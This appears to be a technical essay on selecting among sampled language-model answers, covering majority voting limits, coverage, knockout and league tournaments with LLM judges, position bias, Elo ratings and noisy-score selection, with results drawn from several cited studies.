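Suppose a language model gives answer A to a question with probability p and a rival answer B with a smaller probability q. Each draw adds one to A's lead over B if the model answers A, subtracts one if it answers B, and otherwise leaves the lead unchanged. The average change per draw is p − q, which is positive. By the law of large numbers, A's lead divided by the number of draws approaches p − q, so A eventually pulls ahead of B and stays ahead. If A is the model's most likely answer, this holds against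 every rival, so A eventually wins the vote.

By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, the chance that B has at least as many votes as A after n independent votes is at most e^(−n(p−q)²/2). The number of votes needed therefore grows with the inverse square of the gap p − q. If the two leading answers have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.30, about 100 votes are enough for the modal answer to win 99% of the time. If the probabilities are 0.40 and 0.35, it takes about 1,600.

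In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove that, as the number of samples grows, the vote's accuracy on a question tends to 1 if the modal answer is correct and to 0 if it is wrong. They also prove that coverage tends to 1 in both cases, as long as the model sometimes gives the correct answer. They conclude that the vote's accuracy on a whole benchmark tends to the share of questions whose modal answer is correct, which more samples cannot raise.

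The optimisation pressure of a vote also levels off as the pool grows. The modal answer's probability rises from p towards 1, so it becomes at most 1/p times as likely, and the KL divergence from the model's own answers approaches log(1/p). For p = 0.40, these limits are a factor of 2.5 and 0.92 nats. If the highest-scoring answer has a one-in-a-thousand chance per draw, best-of-1,000 returns it more often than not. To win a vote over 1,000 draws against an answer with probability 0.40, it would have to appear around 400 times, but it appears once on average.

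Majority voting works only if answers can match. Essays almost never match, so each essay gets one vote, and breaking the tie at random is the same as drawing a single essay.

### Small pools

With few votes, the most likely answer often loses. Suppose a model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and a random choice settles any tie. With three votes, A wins outright if it gets two or three, which has probability 0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.352. All three answers get one vote each with probability 6 × 0.40 × 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.21, and A wins a third of those ties, so its total probability of winning is 0.352 + 0.07 = 0.422.

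| Votes | A (0.40) | B (0.35) | C (0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.350 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.422 | 0.352 | 0.226 |
| 5 | 0.443 | 0.355 | 0.202 |
| 9 | 0.480 | 0.356 | 0.164 |
| 101 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| 1,001 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

The last two rows use a normal approximation. Two votes would change nothing, because they either agree or tie.

If B is the correct answer, small votes raise accuracy slightly, because B gains more probability from C than it loses to A. In larger votes, B has almost no chance of winning. A developer who tested only pools of up to nine answers would see accuracy on this question rise slowly and might wrongly expect it to keep rising.

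The same thing can happen across a benchmark. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on 60% of the questions, and on the other 40% it is right 40% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. Its accuracy is 70% with one answer per question, 72.4% with three votes and 70.6% with nine, and it approaches 60% as the number of votes grows. Accuracy on the easy questions makes nearly all its gains in the first few votes, while accuracy on the hard ones keeps falling.

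### Coverage and votes measured on language models

Bay and Yearick measured the gap between coverage and voting on published logs of repeated samples. One log has 256 attempts by Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from 2024, at each of the 500 competition problems in MATH-500. Coverage reached 0.88, but majority-vote accuracy levelled off at 0.45 by about 64 samples. Another log has up to 10,000 attempts per problem by two Llama 3 models, also from 2024, on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems.

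Voting on MATH-500 would do much worse if the winning answer needed more than half the votes. Llama-3.2-1B gives the correct answer more than half the time on only 20% of the problems. The vote gets another 25% right because the wrong answers are scattered, so the correct answer gets the most votes without a majority.

Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, collected 80 answers per question from newer open models. They ran 20 configurations on 120 competition problems from 2024 and 2025, and the strongest was Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a 2025 reasoning model. They also tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on 3,600 questions from SuperGPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level knowledge. Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, used the same SuperGPQA answers to calculate an exact figure for nine votes, which the table includes.

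| Model | Questions | One answer | Vote | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | MATH-500 | 27% | 45% | 88% |
| Llama-3-8B | GSM8K | 77% | 87% | 100% |
| Llama-3-70B | GSM8K | 93% | 97% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Competition maths | 75.6% | 78.3% | 91.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | SuperGPQA | 45.0% | 47.7% (9 votes) | 81.9% (80 samples) |

Voting gained 18 points with the smallest model and less than three with each of the two newer ones. The questions differ, so this doesn't prove that voting helps newer models less. But in all five rows, the vote missed a correct answer that was in the pool for between 3% and 43% of questions. None of these results comes from a current large commercial model.

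Coverage overstates what a model can solve when the questions are multiple-choice. SuperGPQA questions have up to ten options, and 80 random guesses among ten would include the right one 99.98% of the time. Guessing explains much less of the coverage on the competition problems, where the answers are usually numbers or expressions. Qwen3-30B's 91.7% coverage on those problems is therefore better evidence that the model can find solutions that a majority vote doesn't select.

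Hariri and colleagues also tested problems from 2025 and 2026 contests. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 2026 model, had a coverage of 94.6% with 80 samples. The same model then marked each answer without seeing the correct solution. The answer with the highest mark was right on 86.6% of the problems, so even a selector that reads the reasoning missed an available correct answer on 8% of them.

### Questions on which voting lowers accuracy

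Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, had two small 2024 models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answer each of the 198 four-option science questions in GPQA Diamond 64 times. A majority vote over 64 answers was less likely to be right than a single answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Voting still raised average accuracy, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

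Those two results are compatible because the count includes losses of any size. If a model gives the right answer 5% of the time and one wrong answer dominates, voting can lower accuracy by only five points. Accuracy on the worst-affected questions fell by 47 points with Qwen and 46 with Llama, but on a few others it rose by as much as 66 and 70 points. Llama's single answers were also barely better than random guessing, so its most common answer was often wrong.

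One remedy is to vote only on questions where voting helps. Bahuguna tried to identify them by drawing eight answers, accepting the most common one if it made up at least 75% of them, and otherwise holding the full vote. Accuracy was 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, almost the same as always voting, with about a third fewer samples. Agreement was a poor guide to correctness. On the questions where Llama's answers agreed most, the most common answer was right only 28.6% of the time, less often than on those where they agreed least.

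Measuring the model's uncertainty about each token didn't help either. Bahuguna explains that averaging this uncertainty over about 600 tokens of reasoning mostly reflects how fluent the text is.

In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested even smaller models, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B, with five votes on GSM8K and MATH-500. They ran each model at full precision and in a compressed 4-bit version. They compared the vote with the greedy answer, which a model produces by always choosing the most likely next token. The vote replaced a correct greedy answer with a wrong one on 3% to 10.5% of problems and did the reverse on 4% to 12.5%. Voting raised accuracy by 1.5 to 7 points in seven of the eight settings and lowered it by 3 points with 4-bit Qwen on MATH-500.

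That single loss is weak evidence. Each setting had 200 problems, so the vote changed 14 correct answers to wrong ones and corrected 8 wrong ones. If both kinds of change were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 29% of the time.

In most of the harmful cases, the wrong answer won narrowly rather than dominating the pool. When Yang and colleagues combined the two tests for each model, the winner had at most two of the five votes in 80% to 90% of these cases. In 42% to 67% of them, the correct answer was in the pool but lost. Yang and colleagues doubt that more samples are the obvious solution. Still, five votes often fail to identify the model's most common answer when the winner has so few of them, so a larger vote might help on some of these questions and hurt on others.

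### Concentrated answers, correlated voters and uneven difficulty

Three different things can make a large number of votes worth less than it seems, and each has a different remedy.

Concentration is how strongly a model favours a few answers to one question. Bay and Yearick measure it by the effective number of answers, 1/Σp², where p is the probability of each answer. Ten equally likely answers give 10, and three answers with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 give 2.9. On MATH-500, the median effective number for Llama-3.2-1B was about 13 across 256 attempts.

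Bay and Yearick suggest that the effective number of answers is a rough guide to how many votes to draw, and in a worked case they allow a small multiple of it. This guide is unreliable when the top two answers have similar probabilities. In the three-answer example, three votes return the modal answer only 42% of the time, and even 101 votes return it only about 71% of the time. The gap between the top two answers matters more than the number of answers. When the modal answer is wrong, only a change to the answer probabilities or to the selection rule can raise the limit. They propose varying the prompts or mixing models, but they haven't tested whether this raises the vote's accuracy.

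Voters are correlated when they tend to be right or wrong together on the same question. Repeated samples from one model with a fixed prompt and settings are normally independent for a given question. Bay and Yearick checked this by comparing five separate sessions with Llama-3.2-1B and estimated a correlation of 0.0007. The model's majority vote levelled off because its answers were concentrated, not because its samples influenced one another.

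Votes among different models are another matter, because models trained on similar data can share mistakes. If n voters have an average pairwise correlation of ρ, the precision of their average verdict is that of

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent voters, which can never exceed 1/ρ. Bay and Yearick cite a study of nine judge models whose errors had an average correlation of about 0.39. By this formula, the nine were worth about two independent judges.

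Correlation also limits how accurate a majority can become. By Condorcet's jury theorem, a large majority of independent voters is almost certain to be right on a yes-or-no question if each voter is right more than half the time. If the voters are right with average probability s and have correlation ρ, Bay and Yearick approximate the limit as

Φ((s − ½)/√(ρs(1 − s))),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. Voters who are right 65% of the time then reach about 84% when ρ is 0.1, and only 69% when it is 0.39.

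Pooling results from questions of uneven difficulty makes attempts at the same question look correlated. Two attempts at an easy question usually both succeed, and two at a hard one usually both fail, even if the attempts are independent. Bay and Yearick found correlations of 0.4 to 0.6 from this source on GSM8K and MATH. At that level, 10,000 attempts at one question estimate a model's average accuracy on the benchmark only about as well as single attempts at two different questions, but the correlation doesn't limit a vote on any one question.

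Uneven difficulty also slows the growth of coverage. Llama-3-8B solves MATH problems in 27% of its attempts on average. If every problem were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. Bay and Yearick measured how difficulty varies across the problems, and their model of that spread gives about 59%.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tried to separate concentration from dependence between samples when a vote picks a wrong answer. They estimated a model's preferences on each question from some of its runs, simulated independent votes with those preferences, and compared the simulated agreement with the agreement in a held-out run. For five open models with 9 to 122 billion parameters, independent votes reproduced nearly all of the held-out agreement. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, they reproduced 81% to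 93% of it on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME, a mathematics contest.

Preferences that varied between runs could account for all of GPT-4.1's remainder, so it isn't evidence that the samples influenced one another. The GPT-4.1 data also came from a different collection process that didn't record the sampling settings. The study also shows that averages can be misleading. Wrong answers won between 42% and 60% of GPT-4.1's majority votes in the four GPQA settings. If every question had average difficulty and wrong votes spread evenly, they would have won at most 0.6% in three of those settings and 8.8% in the other.

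### Exact accuracy from answer counts

To estimate the accuracy of a majority vote over nine answers, researchers often store a larger pool of answers, draw many random sets of nine from it, and count how often the vote is right. Gui and colleagues developed Plurality-U, a method that calculates the exact average over all possible sets of nine without listing them.

Calculating how often a vote picks the correct answer requires the number of copies of every answer in the pool, not just the number of correct ones. In one example, a pool has 20 answers, eight of them correct. If the 12 wrong answers are identical, a vote among nine randomly drawn answers is right 20.5% of the time. If the wrong answers are all different, it is right 97.8% of the time.

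Suppose a pool of five contains two copies of the correct answer, two of wrong answer X and one of wrong answer Y. There are ten ways to draw three of them:

- Three draws contain both correct answers, so the vote is right.
- Four draws contain one copy of each answer, so the vote is right a third of the time.
- Two draws contain one correct answer and both copies of X, so the vote is wrong.
- One draw contains no correct answer.

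The accuracy is (3 + 4/3)/10, or 43.3%, compared with 40% for a single answer.

Plurality-U does the same for large pools. For each possible number r of correct answers in the draw, it goes through the wrong answers one at a time and counts the ways to take at most r copies of each. It tracks how many answers it has drawn and how many wrong ones tie at r, because a correct answer that ties with t others wins with probability 1/(t + 1). Adding up the draws, each weighted by its probability of winning, and dividing by the total number of draws gives the accuracy. The result is exact for the stored pool and is an unbiased estimate for new answers if the stored ones are independent.

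The differences between vote sizes are small, so exact figures are useful. On SuperGPQA, Gui and colleagues found that increasing the number of votes from 9 to 17 raised accuracy by only 0.19 to 0.56 percentage points for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b at three levels of effort. On 14 pools from older models, the change ranged from a loss of 0.22 points to a gain of 3.33.

The method of matching answers can affect accuracy far more than the number of votes. With nine votes from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500, accuracy was 54.9% when a mathematical checker interpreted the answers. It fell to 37.4% when the program kept only the last boxed answer in each output, because more than a third of the outputs then had no usable answer.

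### Adaptive stopping

A vote can stop early if the winner is already clear. Hariri and colleagues describe two such rules. Adaptive-Consistency stops when the leading answer is very likely to be more common than the runner-up in the model's distribution. Early-Stopping Self-Consistency stops when every answer in a window of consecutive samples is the same. Both save samples on questions where the model is consistent, whether or not it is correct. If a model gives one wrong answer 90% of the time, its first five samples all give that answer 59% of the time.

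*PETS* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) divides a fixed number of samples among many questions, giving more to those where the result is still uncertain and another sample is likely to settle it. On GPQA, this method matched the full vote's result with up to 75% fewer samples than an equal division when it had all the questions in advance, and up to 55% fewer when they arrived one at a time.

These methods are designed to match the vote that an unlimited number of samples would produce. If the modal answer to a question is wrong, matching that vote means returning the wrong answer. The methods therefore reduce the compute that voting needs, but they don't change the modal-answer limit.

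### Weighted votes

Weighting the votes can change which answer wins in the limit. Suppose each sample's vote counts in proportion to a measure of the model's confidence in it. Liu and colleagues show that, as the pool grows, the winner is then the answer with the largest product of probability and average weight. In the three-answer example, B at 0.35 overtakes A at 0.40 if B's average weight is more than 8/7 times A's, or about 14% higher. The weighted vote then tends to the right answer if B is correct, but if A is correct, it fails where an unweighted vote would have succeeded.

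Weighting therefore helps only if confidence distinguishes right from wrong answers to the same question. Bahuguna measured Qwen2.5-7B's confidence as it wrote its chosen option. Across all questions, the share of highly confident samples was about six percentage points higher among correct samples than among wrong ones, but there was no clear difference within a question. Confidence mainly separated easy questions from hard ones. The analysis covers a single model, and Bahuguna added it after review by the workshop that accepted the paper.

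In other tests, confidence was more useful. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method, CISC, which asks the model how likely each answer is to be true and weights each vote by the result. CISC matched the accuracy of plain voting with over 40% fewer samples on average.

Marina and colleagues trained a small program to rank the answers in a pool, using questions with known solutions. The ranking depends on how often an answer appears, how close it is in meaning to the others, how long it is, and how consistent the reasoning behind it is. With Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model, the ranker was more accurate with 18 samples than a plain majority vote with 99 on PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure people and things. With 99 samples each, the ranker's accuracy was higher than the vote's by 6.8% on PopQA and 3.6% on MATH-500,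 both in relative terms. The ranker can choose a correct answer that isn't the most common one, but coverage still limits it because the correct answer must be in the pool.

How often an answer appears is valuable evidence even when confidence scores are available. On the 120 competition problems, Hariri and colleagues also tried ignoring the vote count and choosing the candidate whose tokens had the highest average log-probability. With Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, this method's accuracy fell from 75.6% with one candidate to 65.8% with 80, while a plain vote over the same 80 scored 78.3%.

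## Knockout and league tournaments for ranking AI outputs

In a large majority vote, a correct answer loses if the model gives some wrong answer more often. A judge that compares answers side by side can still pick the correct one. Chen and colleagues worked out how reliable the judge must be for a knockout or a league to succeed.

### The knockout and its guarantee

A language model writes N candidate solutions, including their reasoning, which then enter a knockout tournament. In each match, the same model or another one compares the two candidates K times. The candidate that wins more comparisons advances, with ties broken at random.

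The guarantee rests on two assumptions about the problem in question:

- The model writes a correct solution with probability at least p, which is above zero.
- Whenever a correct solution meets an incorrect one, each comparison independently favours the correct one with probability at least c, which is above one half.

The chance that the knockout returns a wrong solution is then at most

(1 − p)^N + ⌈log₂ N⌉ e^(−2K(c − ½)²).

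The first term is the chance that the pool contains no correct solution. For the second, we follow one correct candidate through the tournament, switching to its opponent if it loses to another correct candidate. The candidate we follow plays at most ⌈log₂ N⌉ matches, and by Hoeffding's inequality it loses each match against a wrong candidate with probability at most e^(−2K(c − ½)²). Adding this bound over all the rounds gives the second term.

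A knockout tournament with N candidates takes N model calls to write the candidates and K calls for each of the N − 1 matches, so the total is at most (K + 1)N. All the matches in a round can run at the same time, so 64 candidates need only six rounds, run one after another.

### How many comparisons are enough

Suppose 20% of candidates are correct, each comparison is right 70% of the time, and N = 32. A perfect judge would succeed 99.9% of the time. For an imperfect one, Chen and colleagues also give a second bound, which tracks the probability p_i that a candidate is correct after i rounds. A winner is correct if both candidates in its pair were correct, or if only one was and the judge picked it. If every comparison is right with probability exactly c, then with K = 1,

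p_{i+1} = p_i² + 2c·p_i(1 − p_i).

The percentage rises from 20% to 26%, 34%, 43%, 53% and 63% over the five rounds. For larger K, c is the probability that the majority of K comparisons is right.

| Comparisons per pair, K | Chance of success | Total calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 63 |
| 3 | 81% | 125 |
| 5 | 89% | 187 |
| 7 | 94% | 249 |
| 9 | 96% | 311 |

Nine comparisons per pair are therefore enough for a 95% chance of success. The 67 from the simplified version of the first bound and the 58 from putting N = 32 directly into the formula are also enough, but far more than necessary.

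The first bound is loose for two reasons. It counts the tournament as lost as soon as the candidate we are following loses to a wrong one, but a pool of 32 contains about six correct candidates on average, so another may still win. Hoeffding's inequality also overstates the risk in each match. With nine comparisons, it gives an upper bound of 49% on the chance of a wrong result, while the true chance is about 10%.

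Adding candidates instead of comparisons would take many more calls. With K = 1, reaching 95% takes 11 rounds, with 2,048 candidates and 4,095 calls. Once most candidates are correct, doubling the pool removes at most 40% of the remaining failures.

These calculations assume that repeated comparisons are independent. Chen and colleagues ran their judges at a low temperature, which makes a model's answers nearly the same each time. Increasing K beyond two for a single model, or beyond four for a mixture of two models, barely changed accuracy. The gains in the table may therefore not occur when a judge keeps repeating the same mistake.

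### How unreliable comparisons weaken pressure

Choosing one of 32 independent candidates can make an outcome at most 32 times as likely, but a knockout with an unreliable judge can't reach that limit. Suppose each candidate's probability of winning a match is at most w, whoever its opponent is. If an outcome has probability q at one level of the tournament, it occupies each of the two places in a match with probability q and, once there, advances with probability at most w, so its probability at the next level is at most 2wq.

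Each level multiplies the probability by at most 2w, so the cap after five levels is (2w)^5.

| Highest chance of winning a match, w | Cap with 32 candidates | Cap with 1,024 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 6.2 |
| 0.7 | 5.4 | 29 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 357 |
| 1.0 | 32 | 1,024 |

At w = 0.7, the cap grows roughly with the square root of the pool size. With 32 candidates, the KL divergence is at most 1.68 nats, compared with 2.50 for best-of-32. An outcome with a one-in-a-thousand chance per draw has at most about a 0.5% chance of winning the knockout. Under best-of-32, its chance is 3.2% if it always has the highest score.

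The judge's errors limit selection for good outcomes as well as bad ones. Repeating comparisons also restores much of the optimisation pressure lost to these errors. If each comparison favours a candidate 70% of the time, a majority of nine independent comparisons favours it 90% of the time, which raises the cap from 5.4 to 19.

The limit w must also hold against every opponent. A judge that is right in 70% of comparisons may still prefer one polished wrong answer almost every time. For that answer, w is close to 1, so noise in the other comparisons doesn't protect against it.

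### The league and its guarantee

The league ranks candidates by their average win rate, measured here by comparing each candidate once with each of K random opponents. Writing N candidates takes N calls and comparing them takes NK calls. All the comparisons can run at once.

The league's guarantee allows the judge to be wrong about some pairs. It requires the model to produce, with probability at least s, correct solutions that are also strong. A strong solution's average win rate against the model's own distribution of answers exceeds that of every wrong solution by at least Δ. The chance of failure is then at most

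(1 − s)^N + 2N e^(−KΔ²/8) + 2N e^(−(N−1)Δ²/8).

The second term covers errors from judging a candidate on too few matches. The third covers the chance that the pool of opponents is unrepresentative.

This bound is even looser than the knockout's. If there are only two possible answers, one right and one wrong, and the judge is right 70% of the time, Δ is 0.2. Guaranteeing a 95% success rate then takes about 2,500 candidates with about 2,500 opponents each. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with 16 candidates, accuracy stopped improving at four or five opponents per candidate.

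A league averages out the judge's noise, so the cap of 2w per level doesn't apply. Suppose a wrong answer has a 1% chance of appearing per draw and wins 80% of its comparisons with any other answer. In a knockout of 32 candidates with one comparison per match, it wins the tournament about 10% of the time. If the other answers are evenly matched, a league with enough comparisons returns it whenever it is in the pool, which is 28% of the time. With 1,024 candidates, the figures rise to 62% for the knockout and almost 100% for the league.

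Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the league's guarantee fails when a wrong answer has an unusually high win rate, a problem that can also affect best-of-n with an imperfect verifier. The knockout's guarantee also fails if the wrong answer beats correct ones more than half the time.

### Cases where only one guarantee holds

Knockout and league tournaments rely on different assumptions, and neither set implies the other. Chen and colleagues show this with two examples. In both, a model gives answer A, the only correct one, 20% of the time, B 20% of the time, and C 60% of the time.

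| | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 60% | 40% |
| A beats C | 60% | 90% |
| B beats C | 90% | 50% |
| A's average win rate | 58% | 72% |
| B's average win rate | 72% | 52% |
| C's average win rate | 40% | 42% |

In the first example, A beats each wrong answer more than half the time, so the knockout's guarantee holds. But a large league picks B, because B does best against C, the most common opponent.

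The knockout's guarantee can have little effect until the pool is large. With 32 candidates and one comparison per match, a round-by-round calculation gives B a 54% chance of winning and A 39%. A's chance exceeds 50% only when the pool reaches 256.

In the second example, A usually loses to B, so the knockout has no guarantee, but a large league picks A. The knockout still returns A 62% of the time with 32 candidates and 63% with 64. Its success rate falls to 49% with 1,024 candidates and eventually approaches zero. A gains in the early rounds by beating C, but in the later rounds of a large tournament, almost all the C answers are gone and A mostly meets B.

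### Tests on exam questions

Chen and colleagues tested both formats with two 2024 models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, and with an equal mixture of the two. On more than 1,000 graduate-level questions from GPQA, the mixture's accuracy rose from 45% with one candidate to 55% with a knockout among 64. A full league among 16 candidates raised it to 53%. Given the same candidates, neither format was consistently more accurate, and the differences were generally small.

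A knockout tournament among 16 outputs raised the accuracy of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, from 60% to 72% on GPQA Diamond. The knockout also beat majority voting over the same number of outputs for every model except Llama.

A knockout needs more calls than a vote over the same pool, but it still did better than votes over larger pools that used more calls. The mixture was more accurate with a knockout among eight candidates (at most 40 calls) than with a vote over 64. QwQ-32B did better with a knockout among four (at most 12 calls) than with a vote over 16. Calls are only a rough measure of compute, since each comparison takes two full solutions as input.

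Accuracy stayed well below 100% because many questions don't satisfy the assumptions. Chen and colleagues selected the questions on which the mixture sometimes answered correctly and its comparisons seemed better than chance. In fresh runs on these questions, the knockout raised accuracy from 55% to 80%.

Chen and colleagues also report gains on MATH-500 and on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, but only in charts. On MMLU-Pro, all three options improved on engineering questions, while on philosophy Llama gained more than the other two. They suggest that comparing two chains of reasoning can expose an error, but helps less when the judge lacks the relevant knowledge. They ran each combination of model and dataset only once and gave no error bars.

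### Comparisons with best-of-n

Chen and colleagues left out best-of-n because it would have required an outside scorer. Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, compared a knockout with best-of-n, using eight candidates per problem. In each match of their knockout, a smaller model compares two solutions under five prompts, each covering one aspect, such as logical soundness or factual accuracy, and the majority verdict decides the winner. In their closest best-of-n baseline, the same model judges each solution alone on the same aspects, and the solution with the most approvals is selected.

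This table shows the accuracy when GPT-5.2 wrote the solutions. HMMT is a mathematics competition like AIME, Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard academic questions, and the chess task is to complete a legal move.

| Selection rule | AIME | HMMT | Humanity's Last Exam | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality vote | 66.0% | 26.9% | 12.0% | 52.7% |
| Best-of-8, trained reward model | 68.0% | 30.1% | 11.7% | 58.3% |
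| Best-of-8, five aspects | 78.0% | 36.6% | 12.7% | 62.0% |
| Knockout, one general question asked five times | 69.3% | 31.2% | 11.0% | 61.7% |
| Knockout, five aspects | 82.7% | 39.8% | 15.0% | 70.0% |

The aspect-based knockout came first in 14 of 15 combinations of model and task. It beat the aspect-based best-of-8 by a statistically significant margin in seven of the ten combinations that Guan and Du tested for significance.

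The knockout format alone doesn't explain the improvement. When the judge only said which solution was better, the knockout did worse than the aspect-based best-of-8 in nine of ten combinations, even with five judgments per match. Asking the judge specific questions seems to matter at least as much as comparing solutions side by side.

The two methods also used unequal amounts of compute. When each pair is shown in both orders, the knockout makes 70 calls per problem, each with two solutions, while best-of-8 makes 40 calls with one solution each. Guan and Du estimate that the knockout can use up to about four times as many input tokens. They tested pools of up to 16 and found the knockout at least as accurate at nearly every pool size. But they didn't give best-of-n a larger pool to match the knockout's compute, so whether a knockout beats best-of-n at equal compute is still an open question.

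They also compared tournament formats on 300 chess problems, using candidates generated by GPT-5.2. A Swiss tournament pairs candidates with similar records for a fixed number of rounds, and double elimination removes a candidate after two defeats.

| Format | Matches among 8 candidates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Knockout | 7 | 70.0% |
| Swiss | 12 | 70.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 or 15 | 72.3% |
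| Full league | 28 | 75.7% |
| Coverage | none | 80.0% |

The majority of the five prompts chose the correct solution in 87.9% of matches between a correct and an incorrect one. Guan and Du conclude that the knockout captures most of the information in the full set of comparisons, and they recommend it because it needs fewer matches. But the league recovered more than half of the correct answers that the knockout missed, so it may be worth using when errors have serious consequences, even though it takes four times as many matches.

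The random draw had a modest effect on the knockout's accuracy. Across five draws per problem, accuracy ranged from 68.7% to 71.3% on this task and from 36.6% to 40.9% on HMMT, where the worst draw only equalled the aspect-based best-of-8.

### Knockouts for grading

Some researchers use a knockout to grade every answer instead of just picking a winner. *Knockout LLM Assessment* averages each answer's marks over all its matches. It tested three Llama judges on university exam answers and machine translations. The judges' average correlation with experts' marks was 0.405 when they graded each answer alone and 0.475 when they graded answers in a knockout and saw each pair in both orders.

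For the largest judge, with 70 billion parameters, the correlation on translations instead fell from 0.397 to 0.268. The researchers suggest that this judge could already grade translations well, so a second translation only added noise.

On the exams, the judges' marks also correlated better with the experts' for answers that survived the first round (0.56) than for the rest (0.48). The researchers attribute this to the extra comparisons, but the survivors are a different group of answers. The researchers also did not have the judges grade each answer alone several times, and averaging those marks might have produced some of the same gain.

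### Order of presentation

Language models often favour a solution because of its position in the prompt. Guan and Du found that when GPT-5-mini judged pairs of solutions written by GPT-5.2, it chose the first only 32% to 36% of the time. With HMMT solutions by Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, it chose the first 68% of the time. The same judge can lean either way, so a fixed correction for its bias wouldn't work.

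Suppose a judge picks the correct solution 95% of the time when it is shown first but only 45% of the time when it is shown second. If the program repeats the comparison many times and always shows the correct solution second, the majority will almost certainly be wrong. If it uses each order half the time, the correct solution gets about 70% of the votes and almost certainly wins.

Chen and colleagues split the comparisons equally between the two orders. Guan and Du ask each question in both orders and keep the preference only if the two answers agree, choosing at random otherwise. With just one comparison in each order, this is no more accurate on average than a single comparison in a random order, and in the example both are right 70% of the time. Combining several such judgments improves accuracy because the position bias then cancels out.

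Having the judge compare each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls and removes only position bias. A judge that prefers longer or more polished answers will still prefer them in either order.

### Rating tournaments

A league can also turn its results into ratings. *Joint Consistency* (2026) describes three common methods. Copeland's method counts wins and losses. Elo updates the ratings after each match. The Bradley–Terry model fits all the ratings to the results at once.

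*Ideation Arena* (2026) uses the Bradley–Terry model to rank language models by experts' votes on the research ideas they generate. If two models have ratings s_i and s_j, the first wins with probability

1/(1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j))).

The program finds the ratings that make the observed votes most likely, then converts them to the Elo scale, where a 100-point lead corresponds to a 64% chance of winning.

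A rating based on few matches is very uncertain. Against evenly matched opponents with known ratings, its standard error is about 110 Elo points after ten matches and 35 after a hundred. *Ideation Arena* warns that a single estimate can't show how uncertain a ranking is when comparisons are sparse.

A single rating per candidate also can't represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Such cycles were uncommon in Guan and Du's data, where each judge's preferences were consistent in 89% to 98% of groups of three solutions.

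*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's Co-Scientist, a group of Gemini-based AI agents that uses Elo ratings to develop scientific hypotheses. Some agents propose and criticise hypotheses, one ranks them in a tournament, and another rewrites them. Having the ranking agent stage a scientific debate between hypotheses improved the rankings and reduced position bias.

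The tournament's results guide new hypotheses, so its optimisation pressure can build up as it does in an evolutionary algorithm. Gottweis and colleagues divided the hypotheses for each of 203 research goals into ten groups by when the system produced them. Both the highest Elo rating and the average of the top ten ratings rose from the earliest group to the latest, with no sign of levelling off.

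The ratings come from the system's own judge, so the increase shows that later hypotheses won more of its comparisons, not necessarily that they were more likely to be true. In a separate blind test on 11 biomedical problems, human experts gave Co-Scientist's hypotheses the highest average marks for novelty and impact among the AI systems they compared.

Laboratory experiments also supported some of its proposals. According to Tech Times' *Gemini for Science Launches With Peer-Reviewed Benchmarks* (2026), Stanford researchers used the system to identify the cancer drug Vorinostat as a possible treatment for liver fibrosis. The drug reduced one disease-related change by 91% in lab-grown liver tissue. Human experts took part in all the laboratory studies that Gottweis and colleagues describe, so these successes don't show how much the tournament contributed. Google began gradually giving researchers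 access to a version of the system in May 2026.

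## Selecting by an imperfect score

Any score can be wrong, as Co-Scientist's judge can, and the damage depends mostly on the kind of error. A larger pool still improves the result under some kinds of error but worsens it under others.

### Random error

Suppose each candidate's score is its true quality plus a random error, and the two are independent and normally distributed, each with mean zero and standard deviation one. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The highest of 16 normal draws is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is 2.50.

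Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average each makes up half of a high score. The winner's expected quality is therefore only 1.25, and its score is too high by the same amount on average. Economists call this the winner's curse because the highest bidder in an auction has often overestimated the item's value.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the general formula. With means of zero, a candidate with score s has an expected quality of

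s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

Under this formula, a higher score always means higher expected quality, so a larger pool still helps. In the example, best-of-1,000 has an expected quality of 2.29. Because of the error, however, it takes about 100 candidates with the noisy score to match 16 with a perfect one.

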